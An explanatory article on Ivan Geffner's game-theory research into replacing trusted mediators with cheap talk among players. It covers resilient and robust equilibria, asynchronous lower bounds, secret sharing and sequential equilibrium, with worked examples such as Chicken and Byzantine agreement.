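# Ivan Geffner's game theory of mediators, commitment and cooperation among AI agents

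## Geffner's career and the problem of the trusted mediator

Ivan Geffner is a game theorist at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Most of Geffner's papers are about whether a group of self-interested parties, or players, who could reach a good outcome with the help of a trusted go-between could also reach it just by talking to each other. Game theorists call the go-between a *mediator*. A mediator is a third party that exchanges messages with the players, follows a strategy that everyone knows, and has no interests of its own. The players' own conversation is called *cheap talk*, because the messages don't directly affect anyone's result and don't commit anyone to anything.

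Geffner earned his PhD in mathematics at Cornell University in 2021 with a thesis on this question, *Implementing Mediators with Cheap Talk*. According to Underline's speaker profile *Ivan Geffner*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern supervised him, and he then became a postdoctoral researcher in the game theory group at the Technion in Israel. He later worked at the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, where he did the research for *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), a paper with Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. The paper gives his affiliation as Utrecht University, where he is an assistant professor in the Mathematical Institute's Mathematical Modeling group, according to the university's staff page *Dr. Ivan Geffner Fuenmayor*.

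The earliest entry under *Ivan Geffner* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is a 2017 paper on counting a type of planar map, a topic unrelated to games. His work on mediators began in 2018 and has since appeared in the *Journal of the ACM*, a computer science journal, and the *Journal of Economic Theory*. Computer scientists and economists had worked on the problem of the trusted mediator separately for decades.

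### Equilibrium, mediators and cheap talk

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no single player gains by deviating alone. Geffner and colleagues illustrate it with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 0 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator −2. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays 1 more than cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Talk cannot help them here, with a mediator or without, because messages leave the payoffs as they were. (Geffner's later work on side payments deals with games like this one by changing the payoffs.)

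Talk does help when the players' difficulty is coordination. The same paper contains an asymmetric game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight, each gets −10, and if both swerve, each gets 0. If only driver 1 swerves, she gets 1 and driver 2 gets 2. If only driver 2 swerves, driver 1 gets 2 and driver 2 gets 0. Each driver does best by going straight while the other swerves. If they choose independently, the only equilibrium in which both randomize has driver 1 going straight with probability 1/6 and driver 2 with probability 2/13. They then crash in one game out of 39 on average, and their expected payoffs are 2/13 for driver 1 and 0 for driver 2.

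A mediator could flip a fair coin and tell one driver to swerve and the other to go straight. Each has good reason to obey, knowing that the other will do the opposite. The average payoffs would then rise to 1.5 and 1.

The drivers can also do this by cheap talk. Each picks 0 or 1 at random and announces it at the same moment as the other. Driver 1 swerves if the picks match, and driver 2 swerves if they differ. As long as one driver picks at random, the other cannot change the odds, so the conversation does what the mediator's coin did. The announcements must be simultaneous because a driver who hears the other's number before choosing her own can decide who swerves.

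### Why a mediator makes hard problems easy

The coin in Chicken is easy to replace because both drivers are allowed to know how it fell and neither has an interest in disrupting the procedure. In Byzantine agreement, a standard problem in distributed computing, some participants may want to disrupt it. Several computers each hold an initial value, such as "attack" or "retreat", and the honest ones must all settle on the same value even though others may be faulty or hostile. Abraham, Dolev, Geffner and colleagues (2018) point out in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* that a mediator makes the problem trivial. Each computer sends the mediator a value, and the mediator sends back the majority value for all of them to adopt. A hostile computer can still lie about its own value, but it cannot tell different things to different computers.

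Without a mediator, a traitor can prevent the loyal participants from agreeing. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes a version of the problem in which a general sends an order to his soldiers. The loyal soldiers must all do the same thing, and they must follow the order if the general is loyal. Suppose there are a general and two soldiers, and one of the three is a traitor. Soldier A hears "attack" from the general, and soldier B reports having heard "retreat". If B is the traitor, A must attack. But the general may be the traitor and may have sent the two soldiers different orders. A sees the same messages in both cases, so A attacks. B reasons in the same way and retreats, so the two loyal soldiers disagree. More rounds of messages don't help, because no protocol of this kind can guarantee agreement when a third or more of the participants may be traitors.

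In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) address the objection that players could simply hire a mediator. They grant that three companies in a negotiation can engage an auditing firm, but argue that alliances on the internet shift constantly and a group may lack the time to find an intermediary that all its members trust. They also concede that players who do without a mediator must still trust that nobody intercepts their messages and, in some settings, that a public-key infrastructure (a system that certifies who owns which cryptographic key) is sound.

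The assumption that a mediator has no interests of its own also matters, as *When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025) shows. The paper studies companies that each route a share of the autonomous cars travelling between two points. One road always takes time 1, and the other takes a time equal to the fraction of cars on it. An even split minimizes the average travel time, at 3/4, but a car on the slow road would rather switch, and a company that cares only about its own cars would send more than half of them down the fast road. The paper looks for a daily routing plan that converges to the even split, that neither cars nor companies want to abandon, and that never has a company hurt all the companies at once to punish one of them.

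Whether such a plan exists depends on F, the fraction of cars that would take the fast road if the companies competed for a single day. The paper constructs a plan when F is above 3/4 and proves that none exists when F is below 3/4. For m companies of equal size, F = m/(m + 1). A single self-interested company directing all the cars is the worst case, with F = 1/2. Two companies (2/3) also fall short, while four (4/5) are enough.

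### The three games and what "implementing" means

Geffner and his co-authors use three games with the same players and payoffs to compare a group that has a mediator with one that doesn't.

In the *underlying game*, each player starts with some private information, called a type, and all players simultaneously choose one action each. Payoffs depend only on the types and the actions. In the *mediator game*, the players exchange messages with the mediator before they act in the underlying game. In the *cheap-talk game*, they exchange messages with each other over private channels before they act. Messages affect payoffs only through the actions that follow.

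A strategy in the cheap-talk game *implements* a strategy in the mediator game if, for every combination of types, both lead to the same probability distribution over the players' actions. The coin announcements in Chicken do this, since each of the two outcomes still comes up half the time. The conversation must also be an equilibrium, which is usually the harder requirement because players can cheat in many ways that a mediator rules out, such as telling two listeners different things. Conversely, players with a mediator can achieve anything cheap talk can by ignoring the mediator, because Abraham and colleagues define mediator games to let players talk among themselves.

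### Coalitions and malicious players

A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by deviating alone, which is too weak a guarantee in many games. Geffner and Halpern (2023), in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, give an example in which each of n players chooses 0 or 1. If at most one player chooses 1, everyone gets 0. If two or more choose 1, those players get 1 each and everyone else gets −1. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone still gets 0, but two players who switch together get 1 each. Everyone choosing 1 is also a Nash equilibrium, and no coalition can gain by deviating from it because 1 is the highest payoff in the game.

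This matters in practice because one person can hold several identities on the internet, particularly on blockchains, so a "coalition" may need no negotiation.

An equilibrium is *k-resilient* if no coalition of at most k players can make all its members better off by deviating, even when the members coordinate and pool their private information. In symbols, write σ for the equilibrium, K for the coalition, τ for its joint deviation and u for payoffs. Then for every K with at most k members and every τ, at least one member i must satisfy

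u_i(τ_K, σ_−K) ≤ u_i(σ),

where σ_−K means that everyone outside K sticks to the equilibrium. With k = 1 this is Nash equilibrium again, and the all-0 equilibrium above is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient. A stricter version, strong k-resilience, demands the inequality for every member of K, so that not even one of them gains. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, who introduced k-resilience in this line of work, used the strict version. They had in mind a player who hijacks other machines on a network, or who bribes or threatens others into joining, and such a player does not need the rest of the coalition to profit.

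Resilience still assumes that the designer understands what deviators want. Halpern illustrates the problem with a bargaining example. If all n agents stay at the table, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition gains by leaving, so everyone staying is k-resilient for every k. But if one agent leaves anyway, for reasons of his own, the others all get 0. Real people do act for reasons a designer may not know. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, almost 70 percent of users shared no files, while the top 1 percent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses with no obvious reward. The literature calls such players *malicious*, but the term covers anyone who may deviate in any way or whose payoffs the designer doesn't know, including altruists and broken computers.

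A strategy profile is *t-immune* if no set of at most t players can lower anyone else's payoff. Most of Geffner's early theorems use a standard that combines t-immunity with k-resilience. An equilibrium is *(k,t)-robust* if t malicious players cannot harm the others and k rational players cannot gain by deviating, even with the malicious players' help. This is stronger than requiring k-resilience and t-immunity separately, because the k players must have no profitable deviation whatever the other t do. A Nash equilibrium is the same as a (1,0)-robust equilibrium. Many games have no robust equilibrium for larger k or t, but a mediator can sometimes supply one.

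### What was known for synchronous systems

Before Geffner, almost all results assumed a *synchronous* system, in which players communicate in rounds and every message sent in one round arrives by the next. The game theorists Françoise Forges, in 1990, and Imre Bárány, in 1992, together showed that cheap talk can implement any Nash equilibrium with a mediator if there are at least four players. They considered a single deviator and no malicious players.

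Cryptographers had meanwhile solved a closely related problem, secure multiparty computation, in which n parties compute a function of their private inputs and reveal nothing beyond its value. The main tool is secret sharing. Suppose Ann's input is 5. She picks a random slope, say 3, and gives players 1 to 4 the values of the line 5 + 3x at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 8, 11, 14 and 17. Any two of these shares determine the line and therefore the secret, its value at x = 0. One share alone reveals nothing if the players do the arithmetic modulo a prime, as real protocols do. Bob shares his input, 2, with the line 2 + 4x, handing out 6, 10, 14 and 18. Each player adds the two shares he holds, and the results, 14, 21, 28 and 35, lie on the line 7 + 7x. Its value at zero is 7, the sum of the two inputs, which Ann and Bob never revealed. Multiplication takes more work, but addition and multiplication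 are enough to compute any function on a finite domain, including whatever a mediator would have computed.

This also explains why four players are needed. If one of the four announces a false total, the other three totals still lie on a line, and no other line passes through three of the four points, so the group can discard the lie. With three players, there would be only two correct points and one false one. Every pair of points defines a line, so nobody could tell which line is right. By the same reasoning, keeping secrets from m players and correcting up to m false shares requires more than 3m players.

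Geffner and Halpern (2021) recount in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* that Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson proved in 1988 that n players can securely compute any function when t of them are malicious, provided n > 3t. In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern added incentives. They showed that if n > 3(k + t), cheap talk can implement any (k,t)-robust equilibrium with a mediator, and the cheap talk is itself (k,t)-robust. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the 1988 protocol already achieved most of this. They note that its inventors never considered payoffs, yet proved a stronger result than Forges and Bárány did later.

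The 2007 paper also settled how far extra assumptions can lower the threshold. Some of the less demanding options give only an approximate implementation, in which a deviator may still gain a small amount ε. One option that gives an exact implementation relies on a *punishment strategy*, a set of actions by which the honest players can leave every deviator worse off than in the intended equilibrium.

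| What the players have | Players needed | Minimum for k = 1, t = 0 | Minimum for k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels only | n > 3k + 3t | 4 | 7 |
| A punishment strategy and known payoffs | n > 2k + 3t | 3 | 6 |
| Broadcast to all players; gain of up to ε | n > 2k + 2t | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography; gain of up to ε | n > k + 3t | 2 | 5 |
| Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure; gain of up to ε | n > k + t | 2 | 3 |

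Abraham and colleagues proved matching lower bounds for the first four rows, several of them by showing that a cheap-talk implementation with fewer players would solve a version of Byzantine agreement known to be unsolvable. These bounds mean that cheap talk cannot replace the mediator in at least one game below the threshold, but it may still do so in others. The two drivers in Chicken, for example, need only private channels.

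All these protocols depend on rounds. A player who has sent nothing by the end of a round has visibly deviated, and the others can respond. On a real network, the message may just be late. Abraham and colleagues called this asynchrony perhaps the most significant issue they had not addressed. Geffner joined Abraham, Dolev and Halpern to work on it, and their 2018 paper raised the requirement from n > 3(k + t) to n > 4(k + t).

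## Replacing a mediator with messages when delivery times are unknown

In an asynchronous system every message eventually arrives, but nobody knows when, so players can't tell a silent player from a slow one. If up to k + t of the n players may deviate, that many may stay silent forever, so the honest players must be able to finish after hearing from only n − (k + t) players. But the players they haven't heard from may just be slow, in which case all the deviating players could be among those they have heard from.

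### Equilibrium under every pattern of delays

Nash equilibrium compares expected payoffs, which require a probability for everything uncertain. Reliable probabilities are rarely available for network delays. Abraham and colleagues instead give control of the timing to a *scheduler*, which repeatedly picks the next player to move and which waiting messages that player receives before moving. The scheduler cannot read messages, and it must eventually deliver every message and give every player still in the game another turn. Otherwise it may do anything. A set of strategies is an *ex post equilibrium* if it is an equilibrium whichever scheduler the players face.

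A player can't write to the scheduler, but can signal to it by sending itself a chosen number of empty messages, which the scheduler can count. The equilibrium must hold for every scheduler, including one that decodes these signals and helps the deviators. The proofs can therefore treat the scheduler and all the deviators as one adversary.

In a (k,t)-robust equilibrium with k of at least 1, delays cannot change any honest player's expected payoff. Suppose a player did better under one scheduler than under another. A third scheduler could act like the worse one until that player sent itself a message and then act like the better one, so sending the message would be a profitable deviation.

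Delays can still change what the players do. For example, if a mediator passes on the first vote it receives, the scheduler decides which vote that is. To implement a mediator in an asynchronous system, cheap talk must therefore produce the same *set* of possible distributions over actions, across all schedulers, as the mediator does. A *weak implementation* produces only distributions that could have arisen with the mediator, but may miss some. Abraham and colleagues note that this can be an advantage if the missing distributions come from bad schedulers.

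### When the conversation never ends

Players may wait forever for a message that a deviator never sent (deadlock), or keep talking forever without acting (livelock). The underlying game still requires an action from each player, and the designer can supply the missing actions in two ways.

A *default move* is an action that the rules of the game assign to any player who never chooses one. A *will*, which Abraham and colleagues take from the game theorists Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart, is a player's instructions for what to do if the conversation never ends. Wills make sense when something can carry them out. In a problem like Byzantine agreement, a default move is more realistic, because a computer that an attacker has blocked from acting in finite time can't act afterwards either.

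The choice matters because honest players can use their wills to threaten to play a punishment strategy if a deviator's silence blocks the conversation. A default move carries that threat only if it happens to be a punishment.

### How many players each guarantee needs

An *m-punishment strategy* is a punishment strategy that works against any m players at once, whatever they do. Abraham and colleagues offer the designer four options.

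| What the designer accepts or assumes | Players needed | Minimum for k = t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact implementation | n > 4(k + t) | 9 |
| Small error | n > 3(k + t) | 7 |
| Exact implementation, with a (k + t)-punishment strategy, known payoffs and wills | n > 3k + 4t | 8 |
| Small error, with a (2k + 2t)-punishment strategy, known payoffs and wills | n > 2k + 3t | 6 |

In a synchronous system, an exact implementation that tolerates the same one rational and one malicious deviator needs seven players, or six with a punishment strategy. Asynchrony raises each number by two. With only seven players, or six and a punishment strategy, the designer of an asynchronous system can still use cheap talk but must accept a small error.

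"Small error" means that the distribution over actions may differ slightly from the mediator's, and that players who deviate may gain, or make others lose, less than a chosen ε. The designer must know how far apart payoffs can be, because a rare failure matters more when the differences are large. If payoffs differ by at most 100 and ε is 1, the proof uses a protocol that fails with probability below 0.5 percent.

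Exact implementation with nine players doesn't require knowing the payoffs, and it works with either deadlock rule because the conversation ends with probability 1. The punishment options need fewer players but assume much more about the game. With eight players, any six must be able to punish the other two. With six players, any two must be able to punish the other four, which few games are likely to allow.

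### How the messages do the mediator's work

The construction builds on a 1993 protocol by Ben-Or, Canetti and Goldreich for secure computation in asynchronous systems. As in the synchronous version, each player hands out shares of its input. The players agree on a set of at least n − (k + t) players whose inputs they will use, and fill in a default value for the rest. They then do the mediator's calculation on the shares. At the end, each player receives the shares of its own recommended action, which only that player can combine.

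Ann's secret from the previous section shows why this takes more than four players, even with a single deviator. Suppose Ann is the deviator and is player 4 of four. She hides her input, 5, on the line 5 + 3x. She sends players 1 and 2 their shares, 8 and 11, but sends player 3 nothing. The group can't wait for player 3, who might be a silent deviator, so it carries on with three confirmed shares. When the players later reveal them, Ann announces 18 instead of her true share, 17. The three points don't lie on a line, so somebody has lied, but the group can't tell who because player 3 has no share to check against the others. Player 3 can't tell whether Ann withheld his share or her message is still on its way.

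With a fifth player, the group would wait for four confirmations. Players 1, 2 and 5 would then hold 8, 11 and 20, which fall on one line, so the group could identify the false share. With m deviators, the group waits for n − m confirmations, and up to m of those players may lie later. That leaves as few as n − 2m honest shares. The group needs at least 2m + 1 honest shares to outweigh the false ones, so n must exceed 4m.

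Ordinary secure computation is not enough to replace a mediator. It guarantees a result the mediator could have produced, which makes it a weak implementation, but some of the mediator's possible results may never occur. It doesn't guarantee an equilibrium either, because its definition doesn't involve payoffs. It also computes a function of the players' inputs, whereas a mediator's advice may depend on the order in which messages arrive.

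Abraham and colleagues close these gaps with a stronger property, *bisimulation*. A cheap-talk protocol m-bisimulates a mediator protocol if every attack on either protocol by up to m players and a scheduler has a counterpart on the other. The counterpart involves the same players and gives the same distribution over actions for every combination of inputs. In part of the proof, the deviators signal their planned strategies to the scheduler, which works out the matching strategies for the other game and signals them back.

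It follows that the cheap talk is also a (k,t)-robust equilibrium. If k rational players, with the help of t malicious ones, could gain by deviating in the cheap talk, bisimulation would give them a deviation in the mediator game that leads to the same actions and therefore the same payoffs. They would then gain in the mediator game too, which its (k,t)-robust equilibrium rules out. For the same reason, t malicious players can't harm anyone. Because bisimulation matches actions rather than payoffs, the designer doesn't need to know the payoffs.

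The 2018 version of the paper stated that the exact protocol uses O(nNc) messages, where n is the number of players, N is the largest number of messages that anyone could send in the mediator game, and c is the number of gates, or elementary arithmetic operations, in a circuit that does the mediator's work. This means that the number of messages grows at most in proportion to the product of n, N and c. The October 2019 version withdrew this formula and gave a bound only for *responsive* mediators, for which the number of messages is polynomial in n and N and linear in c. Roughly, a responsive mediator sends messages only at the start or in reply to new messages, and uses a limited number of coin tosses.

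### Making punishment credible to the deviators

A punishment works only if enough honest players carry it out. If some finish the conversation and play their recommended actions while others are stuck and follow their wills, the deviators may avoid punishment. So in the exact version, each player who is ready to finish sends an "OK" to everyone and waits to receive 3(k + t) + 1 OKs, which is seven when k = t = 1. The protocol guarantees that if one honest player receives that many, all the honest players eventually will.

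The threshold n > 3k + 4t comes from this step. Rational players don't want to block the conversation, because the punishment would leave them worse off. Only the t malicious players might block it, and if one of eight players stays silent, exactly seven remain to send an OK.

The OK procedure isn't available with six players. Up to k + t honest players (two in this case) may finish before the others get stuck. If two players deviate and two others have already acted, only two remain to carry out the punishment, so the designer needs a punishment that works against 2k + 2t players.

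Another problem is that a punishment that is worse than the equilibrium on average may be better for a player who has learned how the game will turn out. Abraham and colleagues construct a game in which players choose 0, 1 or "stop". If more than k players choose "stop", everyone gets 1.1. Otherwise, everyone gets 1 if all the remaining players choose 0, 2 if they all choose 1, and 0 if they disagree. The mediator tosses two fair coins, a and b, and sends player i the remainder of a + bi after division by 2. It then tells everyone to play b. The players expect 1.5, which is more than 1.1, so "stop" looks like an adequate punishment.

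But suppose k is 2 and players 1 and 2 compare their hints. Player 1's hint is a + b and player 2's is a, so the hints match exactly when b is 0. When they match, the two players know they are about to get 1, so they stop sending messages. The conversation then deadlocks, the honest players carry out their wills, and the two get 1.1 instead.

A *minimally informative* mediator solves this problem. It collects the players' inputs, simulates the whole original conversation by itself, and sends each player essentially only the action to play. Abraham and colleagues proved that it can replace the original mediator without losing robustness. Deviators then learn nothing about the outcome until they can no longer block it, and the threat holds throughout the conversation.

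### Why the exact guarantee can't need fewer players

Geffner and Halpern proved in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (*Journal of the ACM*, 2023) that n > 4(k + t) is the best possible general condition. For every n with k + t + 1 < n ≤ 4(k + t), they construct a game with a mediator that has a (k,t)-robust equilibrium which no (k,t)-robust cheap talk implements. The proof uses one construction for groups of at least 3(k + t) players and another for smaller groups.

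#### Larger groups: paying players to expose leaks

For n between 3(k + t) and 4(k + t), the proof starts with a function that no protocol can compute securely. Four agents each hold 0 or 1 and want to compute the majority value, with ties counting as 1. One of them may be malicious. Suppose a protocol did this securely, and the scheduler held agent 4 back until the others had finished.

Suppose first that everyone is honest and the inputs are (1, 0, 1, 1). The first three agents output 1. Agent 1 must not learn who holds the 0, since the output doesn't reveal it. So there must be a run with inputs (1, 1, 0, 1) in which agent 1 sees the same messages. By the same reasoning, there must be a run with inputs (0, 1, 1, 1) that looks the same to agent 2 as the run with (1, 1, 0, 1). Agents 1 and 2 therefore exchange the same messages with each other in all three runs.

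Now suppose every agent holds 0 and agent 3 is malicious. It sends agent 1 the messages from the run with (0, 1, 1, 1), and sends agent 2 the messages from the run with (1, 0, 1, 1). Agents 1 and 2 each hold 0, as they did in the runs agent 3 is imitating for them. If their random choices also match those runs, which happens with positive probability, neither notices anything wrong, and agent 2 outputs 1. The only correct output is 0, so the protocol isn't secure. For larger groups, the same argument uses sets of up to k + t agents in place of single agents.

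Ran Canetti used a similar plan in his 1996 thesis, but had agent 3 trick the other two into giving different outputs. Geffner and Halpern point out that the agents could prevent this by running a consensus protocol at the end, and Canetti agreed that his proof had a problem. In Geffner and Halpern's version, agent 3 makes the honest agents give the same wrong answer.

The impossibility result concerns secure computation. To connect it to mediators, Geffner and Halpern use a game that a mediator can run safely, but in which any cheap-talk replacement for the mediator would have to be a secure computation. Rewarding players for a correct output doesn't ensure this, because they could compute the function securely and then announce all their inputs. The inputs would no longer be secret, but no player would have a reason to deviate.

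The game therefore lets players bet on the others' inputs. Let p be the probability of guessing all the inputs correctly from the output and the guessers' own inputs. A correct guess adds 1/p − 1 to the payoff, and a wrong one subtracts 1. If p is 1/4, a correct guess adds 3, and the average gain is ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0. If the conversation leaks enough to raise the chance to 1/2, the average gain is ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. Any leak makes betting a profitable deviation, so a cheap-talk equilibrium can't leak. When k is 0, there are no rational players to tempt, so a successful guess lowers the honest players' payoffs instead, which t-immunity forbids.

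A bet counts only if exactly k + t players make the same guess. Otherwise a deviator could pass its input to a partner and then act honestly, and the partner's correct guess would look like luck. Because of this rule, the game detects leaks only to coalitions of exactly k + t players. Geffner and Halpern call the resulting guarantee *strict* secure computation, meaning security against exactly a given number of attackers.

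A protocol that is secure against exactly t attackers may be insecure against fewer, because a larger coalition may be entitled to learn more. For example, with t = 2, each agent might hide a secret bit on a line, as Ann did. The function's output includes everyone's shares, each in a code that only its recipient can undo. Two attackers can decode two shares of every secret and so work out all the secrets from the output alone, but one attacker can't. If the agents then announce their secrets, the protocol is secure against exactly two attackers, who learn nothing new, but insecure against one, who learns all the secrets.

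This weaker kind of security is enough for the proof because the majority argument also rules it out when n is between 3(k + t) and 4(k + t).

#### Smaller groups: paying players to cause disagreement

The majority argument doesn't cover smaller groups. With n ≤ 2(k + t), strict secure computation is trivial because agents can ignore their inputs and all output the same fixed value. The range between 2(k + t) and 3(k + t) was still open. For n ≤ 3(k + t), Geffner and Halpern instead use *weak consensus*, which requires all honest agents to output the same value. If every agent is honest and starts with the same value, they must output that value. Leslie Lamport proved in 1983 that the one-third limit on Byzantine agreement applies to this easier problem too.

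In the constructed game, each player picks a bit and declares itself "good" or "rational". Everyone gets 1 if more than k + t players declare themselves rational, or if exactly k + t do and two of the others pick different bits. Otherwise everyone gets 0. When k is 0, the payoff of 1 becomes −1 in both cases. The mediator sends everyone the first bit it receives, and the players declare themselves good and pick that bit. Deviators can't make honest players disagree, because the mediator sends every player the same bit.

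Suppose a cheap-talk protocol implemented this equilibrium. If k + t deviators could make two honest players pick different bits, they could declare themselves rational and get a payoff of 1 instead of 0. An equilibrium rules out such a gain, so the honest players always agree. And if everyone is honest and starts with the same bit, they pick that bit, just as they would with the mediator. The protocol would therefore solve weak consensus, which Lamport showed is impossible for a group this small.

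#### What the bound rules out

With one rational and one malicious deviator, nine players can replace any mediator exactly. For each group size from four to eight, at least one mediator cannot be replaced. Other mediators may still be easy to replace, as with the synchronous bounds. For example, in the earlier game where everyone gets the highest payoff by choosing 1, a group of any size can do without a mediator who recommends 1. A designer with fewer than nine players therefore has to examine the particular game to find out whether its mediator can be replaced.

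The theorem also does not rule out the options in the table that need fewer players. For an implementation with a small error and no punishment strategy, n > 3(k + t) cannot be improved, because Abraham, Dolev and Halpern had already proved that limit for synchronous systems. For an exact implementation with a punishment strategy, Geffner and Halpern left open whether n > 3k + 4t can be improved.

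## Ruling out empty threats, and when a mediator is still needed

Suppose player A threatens to destroy the world unless player B gives her one dollar. B pays, and A leaves the world alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, because B does better by paying than by facing the threat, and A loses nothing by making a threat she never has to carry out. But if B refused, A would hardly want to destroy the world. Nash equilibrium allows such empty threats because it only requires players' plans to be optimal in the situations that arise when everyone follows them. The punishment strategies described earlier can have the same weakness, since a punishment may hurt the players who carry it out.

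A *sequential equilibrium*, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson defined in 1982, rules out such threats. It requires each player's plan to be optimal, given her beliefs, at every point in the game, including points that players reach only if someone deviates. A's threat fails this test unless she would prefer to destroy the world once B had refused.

The definition has to include beliefs because players often can't see everything that has happened. As long as everyone follows the equilibrium, a player can work out how likely each possibility is with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. After a deviation she can't, because what she has seen has zero probability in the equilibrium and the formula would require dividing by zero. Kreps and Wilson therefore imagine that players make every possible mistake with some small probability, so that Bayes' rule always applies.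 The beliefs are the limit as these probabilities approach zero. Different assumptions about which mistakes are more common can lead to different beliefs, and the definition permits any of them.

In a *k-resilient sequential equilibrium*, each coalition of up to k players pools what its members have seen and forms a joint belief. No coalition ever believes that it could make all its members better off by deviating.

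### The same thresholds without empty threats

In *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 2024), Geffner and Halpern prove that n players can use cheap talk to implement any k-resilient sequential equilibrium of a game with a mediator if n > 3k in a synchronous system, or n > 4k in an asynchronous one. They assume that the mediator's probabilities are rational numbers, so that messages can have finite length. Earlier work had shown that implementing Nash equilibria already requires this many players in general, so ruling out empty threats doesn't require more players.

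For k = 1, the economist Dino Gerardi proved in 2004 that five players are enough in a synchronous system. Geffner and Halpern lower this to four, the smallest number that works for every game. Their theorem covers only rational coalitions, not the t malicious players included in a (k,t)-robust equilibrium.

The difficult part of the proof is handling what players do after someone else deviates. Geffner and Halpern illustrate it with a game in which, for n = 4 and k = 1, each player chooses a number from 1 to 4. Everyone gets 0 if the players choose at least three different numbers, and 1 otherwise. A mediator gives each player a different number, picking one of the 24 possible arrangements at random. Everyone then gets 0, but no player can do better by deviating alone, because the other three still choose three different numbers.

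The players replace this mediator with secret sharing, as in the earlier protocols. For the random choice, each player secretly picks a number from 1 to 24, and the remainder when the sum is divided by 24 determines the arrangement. If even one player picks at random, the others can't influence the result.

Now suppose player 1 receives messages that can't all be correct. If she thinks the confusion may have led two of the others to the same number, she should ignore her own number. For example, if the others choose 2, 2 and 3, she gets 1 by choosing 2 or 3, and 0 by choosing 1 or 4. If the others choose three different numbers, she gets 0 whatever she does, so deviating doesn't hurt her in that case. Following the protocol is then no longer optimal, so the protocol isn't a sequential equilibrium.

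### Paranoid beliefs

Geffner and Halpern solve this problem with *k-paranoid* beliefs. A coalition of up to k players believes, whatever it has seen, that any wrong messages from outsiders went only to its members. It also believes that the content of those messages was random and independent of what the senders knew.

Given these beliefs, player 1 concludes that the other three have been truthful with each other. The protocol tolerates one deviator, so they can finish it correctly whatever she does, and they will choose three different numbers. She has learned nothing about those numbers from the wrong messages. She can't raise her payoff above 0, so she has no reason to abandon the protocol.

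Geffner and Halpern then have to show that such beliefs can arise from rare mistakes. This is easy for one coalition, because we can assume that lies to its members are rare and lies to anyone else are far rarer. But every coalition must be paranoid at the same time, and all their beliefs must come from the same pattern of mistakes.

Making all lies equally rare doesn't work. Suppose there are five players, each lie has probability 1/m, and player 1 receives four wrong messages in round 2. Four separate lies have probability 1/m⁴. If a single lie between two other players in round 1 could have caused all four messages, that explanation has probability about 1/m, so it is much more likely. Player 1 would conclude that the others have been misled too.

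The proof therefore makes later lies much more likely than earlier ones. With n players, a lie in round r has probability m^(−1/(2n)^r). For five players and m = 10¹⁰⁰, the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ in round 1 and 10⁻¹ in round 2. Four separate lies in round 2 then have a probability of 10⁻⁴, which is a million times the probability of one lie in round 1. As m grows, lies in both rounds become rarer, but the ratio between these two probabilities grows without bound. In the limit, player 1 is certain that the four messages were lies meant for her.

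Sequential equilibrium permits these beliefs, but they are not a very plausible description of real errors. Geffner and Halpern choose the pattern of mistakes because it makes the proof work, and don't argue that real mistakes follow it. A computer that breaks down in round 1 may well send wrong messages to everyone from then on, and those messages may reveal something about its data. If player 3 sends wrong messages to both player 1 and player 2, each wrongly believes that she is the only target. In the game with four numbers, a player with more ordinary suspicions would have a reason to deviate.

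These doubts matter only once someone outside the coalition has deviated. If everyone else follows the protocol, no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating, and this guarantee doesn't depend on paranoia. The protocol also contains no threats, because a player who can't continue stops taking part. But a designer who expects broken or hostile participants will get more use from the robust protocols, which need more players but don't depend on what players believe about errors.

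### Which outcomes players can reach by talking

The theorem also gives a simple description of what a large enough group can achieve by cheap talk. In Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only her own action, and no player gains by disobeying. The coin in Chicken is an example. In a *communication equilibrium*, the players first report their types to the mediator, and no player gains by lying, disobeying or both. Suppose two players each have a type of 0 or 1, and each gets a payoff of 1 for choosing the product of the two types. Both can report their types to a mediator, who tells them the product.

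Geffner and Halpern show that in a synchronous system with n > 3k, the outcomes of k-resilient sequential equilibria in cheap talk are exactly the k-resilient correlated equilibria if players have no private information, and exactly the k-resilient communication equilibria if they have private information. A designer can therefore work out, without analysing the conversations themselves, what a group could achieve by talking.

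In an asynchronous system with n > 4k, different delays may lead to different correlated equilibria, but each player's expected payoff must be the same in all of them. Geffner and Halpern don't expect a similarly simple description for games with private information, because a mediator can't tell whether a player has withheld her type or whether her message is late.

### One sender and one receiver

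The replacement theorems need at least four players. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) studies games with only two, a *sender* who knows the state of the world and a *receiver* who doesn't but chooses the action. For example, the sender may be a prosecutor trying to influence a judge's verdict. Both players' payoffs depend on the state and the action, and they can talk for as many rounds as they like.

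The *value of mediation* is the best result an equilibrium with a mediator can give, divided by the best result an equilibrium with direct talk can give. The result can be either player's payoff, a combination of the two, or an outsider's payoff. The value is never below 1, and a value of 1 means the mediator adds nothing.

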